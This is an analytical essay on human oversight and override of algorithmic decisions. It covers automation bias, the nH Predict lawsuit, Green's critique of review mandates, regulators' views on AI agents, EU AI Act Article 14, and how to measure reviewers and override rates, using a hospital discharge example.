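A second reviewer can make review worse. Suppose one doctor finds 60% of unsafe discharges. A second doctor who is just as good and works independently would find 60% of those the first missed, for a total of 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is checking, and finds only 35%, together they find 58%, slightly less than one attentive doctor would find alone.

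The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, who can work either in sequence, confirming or challenging the first reviewer's answer, or in parallel, with neither seeing the other's answer. Parallel review prevents the first opinion from swaying the second, but it does not stop either reviewer from becoming less careful, so the organisation would also need to track how many errors each one finds.

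### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias affects specialists as well as beginners. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

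Showing reviewers the system's reasons does not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did harm when they came with limited explanations that were easy to follow. The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easier. An explanation is therefore useful to a ward doctor if it lists facts to verify, such as the name of the carer at home, but not if it only says that the patient resembles others who recovered well, which gives the doctor nothing to check.

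Rare errors are easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. In the hospital, about one in 40 patients who set off neither trigger is unsafe to send home, so a doctor reviewing these patients would agree with the scheduler dozens of times in a row.

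A more accurate system still lets fewer errors through. With Wolfe's figures, volunteers would miss 35 tools in 1,000 images that contained 500, and only three in 1,000 images that contained ten. But the human check contributes less as the machine improves. By contrast, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a bank whose tool for drafting credit reports extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, so its reviewers have constant reminders to check.

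Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Gaube and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using an AI tool, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool after its introduction. The study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause. If the tool was the cause, a hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback would need them to keep practising without it.

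### Does time pressure turn reviewers into box-checkers?

Sarma argues that AI changes the people who review its output. An organisation that produces work faster sets tighter quotas for checking it. Reviewers no longer have time to ask whether a diagnosis is justified, so they check whether it has the expected form and aim to clear the queue. The outputs look increasingly authoritative, so fewer problems come to light. Management sees smooth progress and raises the quota again. Sarma adds that people can recover their judgement if the organisation redesigns the work.

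Some evidence fits this account. Robodebt's volume targets discouraged careful checking, and the EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to judge each item. Advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Sarma presents the process as a logical consequence of what optimisers are, but whether reviewers behave this way is an empirical question. Sarma's main evidence is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of research on complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seems reliable. They found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, which supports the point about workload. They also found that automation bias affects experts and that instructions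 do not prevent it.

More time would therefore help, but it would not be enough. Wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment even though they had no queue of real patients to clear. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiments put the company first even though they had no quota of checks to meet. Two other measures have some support. According to research the EDPS cites, showing trainees actual failures of the system can reduce automation bias. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This second measure takes longer, so an organisation that adopts it has to accept fewer reviews or hire more reviewers.

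### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A target can also leave a reviewer with only nominal authority. Patients' families allege that this happened at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In the 2023 lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that the company used these predictions to deny care and override the patients' own doctors.

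The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. The lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, and one extra day is a 5% deviation. If the target applied to the average of a reviewer's cases, the reviewer could give one patient an extra day only by cutting a day from other patients' stays.

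UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. According to the company, the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need, and decisions follow Medicare rules and the terms of the patient's plan. This account and the reported target could both be accurate. The software might never issue a denial, but staff who had to stay close to its prediction might still deny coverage because of it.

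The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Of 10,000 denials, this would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The reversals cast doubt on the initial review of those 20 cases, but they are weak evidence about the other 9,980 and don't give an error rate for the algorithm, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

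In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law takes precedence over them. The judge allowed two claims to proceed, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke that promise. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

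### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Some governments treat human review as the condition that makes an algorithm acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Stricter policies include Canada's, which requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI, and Washington State's, which requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition.

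Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption that people can reliably do the checking these policies require. Requiring a reviewer also does harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the person who checks it, without having to defend the system itself. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is especially easy to satisfy, because adding a clerk who approves everything is enough to comply.

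Green proposes a two-stage remedy. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision. It may not use a system that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It must also provide evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency then publishes the justification and may start using the system only after public review and approval.

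For the discharge scheduler, this would reverse the usual order. Before installing the scheduler, the hospital would have to show that doctors with its list make better discharge decisions than doctors without it, and that they catch enough of its errors. Appointing a doctor to check the list would not be enough to call the arrangement safe.

One weakness of the argument is that unreliable review can still be worth having. The reviewer who corrects nine of the 15 errors among patients without confirmed care saves nine people from an unsafe journey home. Green could reply that the hospital will use those nine to excuse the other 31 unsafe discharges each week. That is a good reason to publish both numbers, but it does not justify removing the reviewer.

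The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms effectively is also mixed. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so the critique applies only to real-time oversight. It leaves open whether people do better when they examine aggregate results or decide whether to retrain a system.

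Requiring proof before use also has limits. Doctors in a trial know that someone is watching them, and a trial of a few weeks cannot show whether they will still be alert after two years of mostly correct recommendations. Waiting for proof also does harm if the existing way of working is worse than the algorithm. A small trial under close supervision could produce the evidence Green wants without exposing every patient. Requiring public approval suits a government agency better than a private firm, which has no obvious public to ask. Residents may also struggle to judge a technical report.

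### Accountability when nobody can check every case

Financial regulators have similar doubts, for a more practical reason. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. In the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, June 2026), a deputy governor of the Bank said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggested that finance may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability.

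In 2026 the Financial Stability Board published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft of 12 voluntary practices. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. It lists six models of oversight and recommends "human-in-command" for agents, in which people set the limits of an agent's autonomy instead of approving each decision. As agents multiply, other AI systems would monitor them and alert people when an agent's behaviour drifts. The institution and named individuals would remain accountable.

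People can keep control of an automated system with less review if they approve its rules instead of checking each decision. One bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud, far too many for anyone to check. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year. The fall does not show how much the analysts contributed, but they have time to review each rule, which would be impossible for each transaction.

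The hospital would not have found its patient with the broken lift through accountability alone. An accountable executive has a reason to set up checks that work, but only if they learn about the failures. Using AI to monitor AI can also fail if both systems have the same blind spots, as the two agents in Project Vend did.

The FSB still supports case-by-case approval. For agents that handle money, its draft recommends that one or two people approve payments above a threshold. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that in October the FSB called for more human oversight of agents and said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Such triggers are compatible with Breeden's remark because they send only some actions to a person.

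### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Unlike the FSB's voluntary practices, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement.

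Overseers must be able to override and halt the system, understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

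According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments now in force, these duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Such systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

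A stand-alone system that is on the market before the 2027 date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it left the design largely unchanged. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

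Part of Green's criticism does not apply to Article 14, because the article requires people who can understand and stop a system, and a clerk who approves everything would not meet that requirement. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers catch, so a provider could supply every control it mentions for a reviewer who finds one error in five. The article also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent this bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance with such requirements is hard to test.

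### Testing a reviewer

Organisations often look at how often reviewers agree with the system, but this is a poor measure of how well they review. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That might mean that the officers deferred to it or that it was usually right. If 40 of a hospital system's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would agree with the other 960. A reviewer who rejected 40 at random would have the same agreement rate but would stop only one or two of the unsafe ones on average.

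A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Airport security staff already use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed one. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, because the exercises keep reviewers alert as well as measuring their performance.

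Suppose the hospital plants 50 unsafe recommendations and a doctor finds 30. The detection rate is 60%, but another 50 would probably give a somewhat different result. If p is the share found and n the number planted, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is roughly 46% to 74%. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

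Whether 60% is good enough depends on the cases. About 2.5% of patients who set off neither trigger are unsafe to send home. For this group, an unsafe discharge causes £5,000 of harm and a review costs £30, so review is worth its cost if the doctor catches more than about 24% of errors. The low end of the interval is well above 24%. If the doctor had found 12 of the 50, the interval would run from 12% to 36%, and the hospital could not tell whether the reviews were worthwhile.

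The hospital also has to count sound recommendations that the doctor rejects, since a doctor who rejected everything would find all 50 errors. The £30 cost of a review includes only £10 for delay and wrong reversals. If the doctor wrongly keeps one patient in ten in hospital for another night, at £300 a night, wrong reversals alone cost about £30 per review, which raises the total to at least £50. The detection rate then has to exceed 40%.

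Finding an error is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. If the doctor flags 30 of the 50 planted cases but the transport has already left for 12 of those patients, review would have prevented 18 unsafe discharges, or 36%. Measuring detection alone would not reveal this problem, so the hospital should follow each planted case until the patient would leave. A second doctor who knows about the test should be ready to stop any discharge that gets that far.

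Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A doctor would notice an invented patient on their own ward, so the hospital would have to use real patients and plant a false recommendation to discharge them. Some errors should also be impossible to find in the records, because a doctor who never telephones patients' families would score too well on a test made up only of abnormal blood results. For example, the hospital could ask a volunteer's relative to mention the broken lift only if the doctor calls.

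Planted errors should be about as rare as real errors are in ordinary work, because people find more errors when they expect more. A test with 50 errors in 100 cases would probably overstate how well a doctor catches errors in ordinary work. Planting five errors a week among several hundred ordinary cases would take ten weeks to reach 50, but the result would be more realistic.

The same method can measure automation bias. Suppose doctors find 40 of 50 errors when they judge the patient before seeing the scheduler's recommendation, and 30 of another 50 when they see it first. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 38. That would be some evidence for hiding the recommendation until doctors have made their own judgment, though the hospital would need a larger test to know how much this helps.

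If a doctor does badly on the test, the hospital should check the workload before blaming the doctor. It could repeat the test with half as many cases per shift. If the detection rate rises from 30% to 60%, the doctor could do the work but had too many cases.

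## Override: when a person may overrule a decision

Overriding an automated system means replacing a decision it has made with a different one. For example, a doctor who spots an unsafe discharge can prevent it only by overriding the scheduling system. Writing "I disagree" in the notes is not an override if the patient still leaves, and neither is changing the system's settings, because that affects only later decisions.

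Some overrides are hard to detect because staff make them by entering false data. A doctor who wants to keep a patient in hospital might record a fever the patient does not have, so that the scheduler removes the patient from the discharge list. The records would then show an ordinary decision about a patient with a fever, with no sign of an override. Staff have more reason to do this if the rules make open overrides difficult.

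It also matters whether a decision takes effect when nobody steps in. At the online retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price most products, and managers monitor and can override them. A price can stand even if no manager has looked at it, whereas a bail judge who receives a recommendation has to decide every case.

### What the rule has to settle

An override rule specifies who may overrule the system, on what grounds and in which direction. It also states whether they must give a reason or get a second signature, whether the override takes effect immediately, and what must be recorded.

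*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a bail court in a large American city where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges could freely override its recommendations in either direction, although the law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The officers who prepared the reports could also recommend an override, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

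Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would have to leave home triggered a "mandatory" flag. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without an investigation, but not to investigate a case with a low score.

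### More errors, less harm

Suppose doctors review all 1,000 of the scheduler's weekly discharge recommendations and can keep any patient in. They correct 60% of the 40 unsafe ones, which is 24, and overturn 5% of the 960 sound ones, which is 48, so two-thirds of their overrides are mistakes. Their review raises the hospital's weekly errors from 40 to 64, of which 16 are unsafe discharges and 48 are needless stays.

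The overrides prevent 24 unsafe discharges a week and cause 48 needless stays, so they still do more good than harm if an unsafe discharge is more than twice as bad as a needless stay. At the figures used earlier, £5,000 for an unsafe discharge and £300 for an extra night, it is almost 17 times as bad. The overrides prevent £120,000 of harm a week and cause £14,400. After paying £20,000 for the doctors' time, the hospital is £85,600 better off.

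More generally, let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of sound decisions that they overturn. If H is the harm from an uncorrected error and N the harm from overturning a sound decision, overriding pays when

H/N > (1 − e)f/(ed).

For the hospital, the right-hand side is 0.048/0.024, or 2. If a better scheduler made only ten unsafe recommendations in 1,000, and doctors still overrode the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations, this ratio would rise to 8.25. A hospital that upgrades its scheduler should therefore recheck whether overrides are still worthwhile.

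The costs also determine how sure a doctor needs to be. Keeping a patient in for £300 is worthwhile whenever the chance of £5,000 of harm is above 6%. If a doctor keeps in ten patients who each have a 10% risk, on average nine of them would have come to no harm if discharged, but keeping in all ten was still the right decision. If the hospital judged doctors by the share of their overrides that proved necessary, it would discourage worthwhile overrides like these.

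### Towards caution only, or both ways?

Suppose the same doctors could also send home patients whom the scheduler would keep. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are well enough to leave. The doctors find 60 of them but wrongly send home 45 (5%) of the other 900. Errors fall from 100 to 85, but harm rises, because the hospital saves £18,000 on 60 nights and causes £225,000 of harm through 45 unsafe discharges. With the same skill, the doctors do good when they override towards caution, even though errors rise.

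This argument for one-directional rules is strong where one kind of error is much worse than the other, but weaker where the cautious choice also hurts somebody. Detention may protect the public at the defendant's expense, and an investigation may protect a child or put innocent parents through an ordeal. People who write a rule that makes it easier to detain or investigate have already decided whose harm counts for more.

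A strict one-directional rule also prevents people from correcting a system that is too cautious. If the scheduler began keeping hundreds of healthy patients in hospital, the doctors could not overrule it. The hospital could instead allow overrides in both directions, on different terms.

| | Keeping in a patient whom the scheduler lists | Sending home a patient whom the scheduler would keep |
|---|---|---|
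| Who | Any doctor or senior nurse on the ward | The consultant responsible for the patient |
| Grounds | Any specific concern about the patient | A fact the scheduler lacks that makes the discharge safe |
| Reason | One line, by the end of the shift | In writing, before the patient leaves |
| Second signature | None | A doctor with no stake in the number of free beds |
| Takes effect | At once | After the second signature |

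If a limit is what keeps the patient in, sending her home requires a waiver as well.

Requiring a second signature for the cautious overrides would probably do harm. Suppose a second doctor blocks half of the 48 needless stays but also four of the 24 useful corrections. The hospital saves £7,200 by avoiding 24 needless nights, but four more unsafe discharges cause £20,000 of harm.

### Overruling the machine on its own goal

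The reviewer in the arithmetic is hypothetical, and real reviewers may do better or worse. Most field studies compare the results of people's overrides with what the system would have achieved on the goal it was built for, and people usually do worse.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms wanted people who would stay, since half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began, managers made on average 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher,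 the people hired stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

This study did not randomly assign discretion, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. But another comparison also counts against the managers. Some applicants they passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, and those rated green or yellow stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

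In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report a similar result at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Bail decisions are harder to assess, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases indicate how such defendants behave when they are free. The researchers used this evidence to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They held the share constant because a lenient judge would otherwise seem inaccurate simply for releasing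 more people.

In 37,855 cases before 62 judges, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a less discouraging trial, in which judges who received a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and had error rates on reoffending that did not differ significantly from those of the control group.

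An organisation may have a reason to let people overrule a system even if they make its decisions worse, because they may be more willing to use a system they can overrule. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment in which 292 students predicted how other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from a person, and the two estimates were almost identical. When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points.

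The adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones. If a hospital's doctors would otherwise refuse to use the scheduler, letting them adjust its decisions might be worth some lost accuracy, but the hospital would still need another safeguard against large errors.

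### Information the system lacks

The merchants' overrides raised the retailer's profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, whereas a merchant may know why customers have started asking for it.

A fault in Allegheny County's software let researchers test whether people notice what a system has missed. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for instance for a family's past contact with the welfare services, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with staff decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

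Staff used their own judgement as well as the faulty scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They closed a third of the flagged cases without investigating, although this required a supervisor's signature.

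Staff had heard the call, could open the family's records and had learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but could not test them separately. People who join after an organisation adopts a system may never acquire the same skill. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only short profiles to base their decisions on.

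In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing errors that hardly anyone would miss. Unsupervised pricing algorithms listed a textbook at $23 million, and thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A shopkeeper needs no special skill to overrule prices like these but must have the power to do so in time.

Extra information can also make decisions worse. The better and worse judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants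 after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Both groups had little chance to find out more, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings rarely lasted as long as five minutes.

The hospital's rule should therefore require the doctor to give a fact that the scheduler lacks, which a doctor who has seen the patient is more likely to have. "The daughter is away until Monday" is such a fact. "She looks frail" may be one too, if the doctor has seen her trying to stand. A doctor who sees only the scheduler's own data and feels uneasy after last week's bad discharge has little to add.

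### Overriding for a value outside the goal

The law gave the bail judges a single aim, so it was fair to judge them by the algorithm's standard. The scheduler is designed to free beds, but a ward doctor also has to keep patients safe. Anyone who measured only beds freed would count every decision to keep a patient in as a loss, including the 24 that prevent an unsafe discharge, and would conclude that doctors should stop overruling the scheduler.

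A milder example comes from a bakery chain in Central Europe, where Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions and interviewed staff. They found that bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using local and sensory information that the system did not consider and acting on motives that made no economic sense but were central to their craft. These findings explain the overrides but do not show that they were good for the chain. That may depend on whether the owner prefers full shelves at closing time or less waste.

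Organisations often hope that people will protect fairness, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research on Allegheny County in which staff reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. It also cites work on pretrial detention in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities.

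The European Commission's experiment with professionals in hiring and lending, mentioned earlier, shows how an override can fail to protect fairness. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had participants in Italy and Germany choose between applicants in 12 pairs. One AI system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while another ignored gender and nationality, and the researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair system showed no gender preference, and those with the biased system favoured men. Participants with AI could reject any recommendation, and often did, but this did not cancel out the bias.

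The finding that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is. They also asked for guidance on when to override, which an organisation can easily provide. If the hospital's rule lists safety at home as a ground for overriding, a doctor can cite it to a bed manager who objects.

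People also consider who will be blamed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. For example, a judge might expect less criticism for a release that the algorithm had recommended. If doctors have to justify every override but never have to justify agreeing, agreement becomes the safer choice for them. The hospital could reduce this pressure by also asking them to explain a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

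### Why people may never learn which is better

Doctors may fail to learn from experience when to trust the scheduler, even if they are rational and have no grudge against machines. In *Is your machine better than you?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) explain why. In their model, a person supervises a machine that makes repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The person starts with a belief about whether the machine is the better judge, makes the best choice for each patient and updates the belief after each result. But only a biopsy produces a result, so if the person overrules the machine and does nothing, nobody learns whether the machine was right.

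When a patient stays in hospital, the hospital doesn't learn whether sending them home would have been safe. Suppose a doctor is unsure about the scheduler's recommendations to discharge people over 80 who live alone, and thinks it equally likely that 1% or 10% of these recommendations are unsafe. The average is 5.5%. At £5,000 of harm per unsafe discharge, the expected harm is £275, which is less than the £300 cost of a night, so the doctor sends the first such patient home.

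If that discharge goes badly, the probability that the scheduler is the good kind falls from 50% to 9% by Bayes' rule, because a bad outcome is ten times as likely with the bad kind. Expected harm rises to £459 per patient. The doctor then keeps everyone over 80 who lives alone in hospital, so sees no further results and has no reason to reconsider. Each good outcome raises the odds that the scheduler is the good kind by only a tenth, so the doctor would keep trusting it after a failure only if at least 22 good outcomes had come first. Even if the true failure rate is 1%, there is about a 20% chance that one of the first 22 discharges goes wrong and the doctor permanently stops trusting a good scheduler.

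Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* concludes that people can constantly override machines for reasons other than mistrust. In its example, telling a doctor to be more open-minded would not help, because the doctor has already drawn the right conclusion from the available evidence.

The hospital cannot send home patients whom a doctor believes to be at risk just to see what happens, so it has to get the missing evidence in other ways. It can check the next day whether the reason for each override was correct, for instance whether the carer was away. It can also assign patients to doctors by a rota, regardless of the patients' condition, as the bail court did with defendants. Strict and lenient doctors would then see similar patients, and the lenient doctors' results would show what would probably have happened to many of the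 patients the strict doctors kept in.

### Reading override rates

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions a person could have overridden. The doctors in the example override 72 of 1,000 recommendations, or 7.2%. Like the agreement rate, the override rate cannot show whether reviewers are any good. The good and bad bail judges, for example, had similar rates.

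Extreme override rates are still worth investigating. If a doctor reviews 200 recommendations in a month and overrides none, luck is an unlikely explanation, since the chance that all 200 were safe is about one in 3,500. The doctor might have unusually easy cases, accept the recommendations because of automation bias, lack the time to check them, or fear the bed manager. A rate near zero would be fine only if the scheduler had become much more accurate, which the hospital could confirm by phoning patients or planting errors.

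A very high override rate may mean that the system is poor, that staff distrust a good system, or that they are pursuing a different goal. Calculating the rate separately for each type of recommendation helps to distinguish these explanations. The bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. The higher rate for detention does not show that they found the algorithm too harsh, because it recommended detaining about 16% of defendants and the judges detained 17%. They disagreed with it about whom to detain, not how many, so a more lenient threshold would not have resolved the disagreement.

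Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct hardly changed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that caseworkers in St Louis homelessness services overrode the usual rule to assign scarce housing more often when people had recently moved out. Overrides were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules might explain that.

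Pokharel and colleagues also show mathematically that an override rate need not reflect how much good the overrides do. In their model, a person has a limited number of overrides and must choose between using one now and saving it. Suppose a doctor has one spare bed tonight and two listed patients still to see. For each patient, staying has an even chance of preventing no harm, and otherwise prevents £4,000 of harm on average. Saving the bed for the second patient is therefore worth £2,000 on average, so the first should get it only if staying would prevent more than that. If every harm were twice as large, the threshold would also double, and the doctor would override just as often. The spread of harm across patients does matter, because the doctor should hold the bed back for longer if a few cases are disastrous and the rest trivial.

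Setting a target for the override rate leads to worse decisions and makes the rate uninformative. Suppose the hospital decides that 4% is the correct rate, because 4% of recommendations are unsafe, and tells its doctors to meet it. They have to drop 32 of their 72 overrides, but they cannot tell which ones are mistakes. If they drop 32 at random, they prevent 13 unsafe discharges a week instead of 24. A minimum rate of 10% would instead require more overrides, and the easiest way for doctors to reach it would be to keep in 28 more patients who were ready to leave. In either case the hospital would see the rate it asked for and could no longer use it to detect a problem. The reported 1% target for nH Predict was a stricter version of the same mistake.

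### When the records call for a redesign

For each override, the hospital should record the scheduler's decision, the decision that replaced it, who made the change and when, the fact it was based on, and what happened to the patient. It should also save what was on the screen at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because the county had kept the scores that staff saw, and nobody could have reconstructed them afterwards.

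When people repeatedly override a system for the same reason, the cause is usually something the organisation could fix, such as a ward's home-care records not reaching the scheduler. If that ward gets ten unsafe recommendations a week and its doctors catch 60% of them, they will override six, and the other four patients will go home unsafely. Counting only the six overrides would make the arrangement seem to work. The harm costs £20,000 a week, so connecting the records would soon pay for itself.

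If nearly all overrides go in one direction, the scheduler's threshold may be wrong, and the oversight body should decide whether to change it. If people override well in one kind of case and badly in another, the organisation can let them override only in the first. The car parts retailer, for example, could let merchants overrule the tool for growing products but not for mature ones.

It is hard to take the override power away from individuals who use it badly, because it is hard to tell who they are. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, but the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify which ones were good. A hospital will rarely have better data on a ward doctor. It would learn more from planted errors, because it knows the right answer in those cases.

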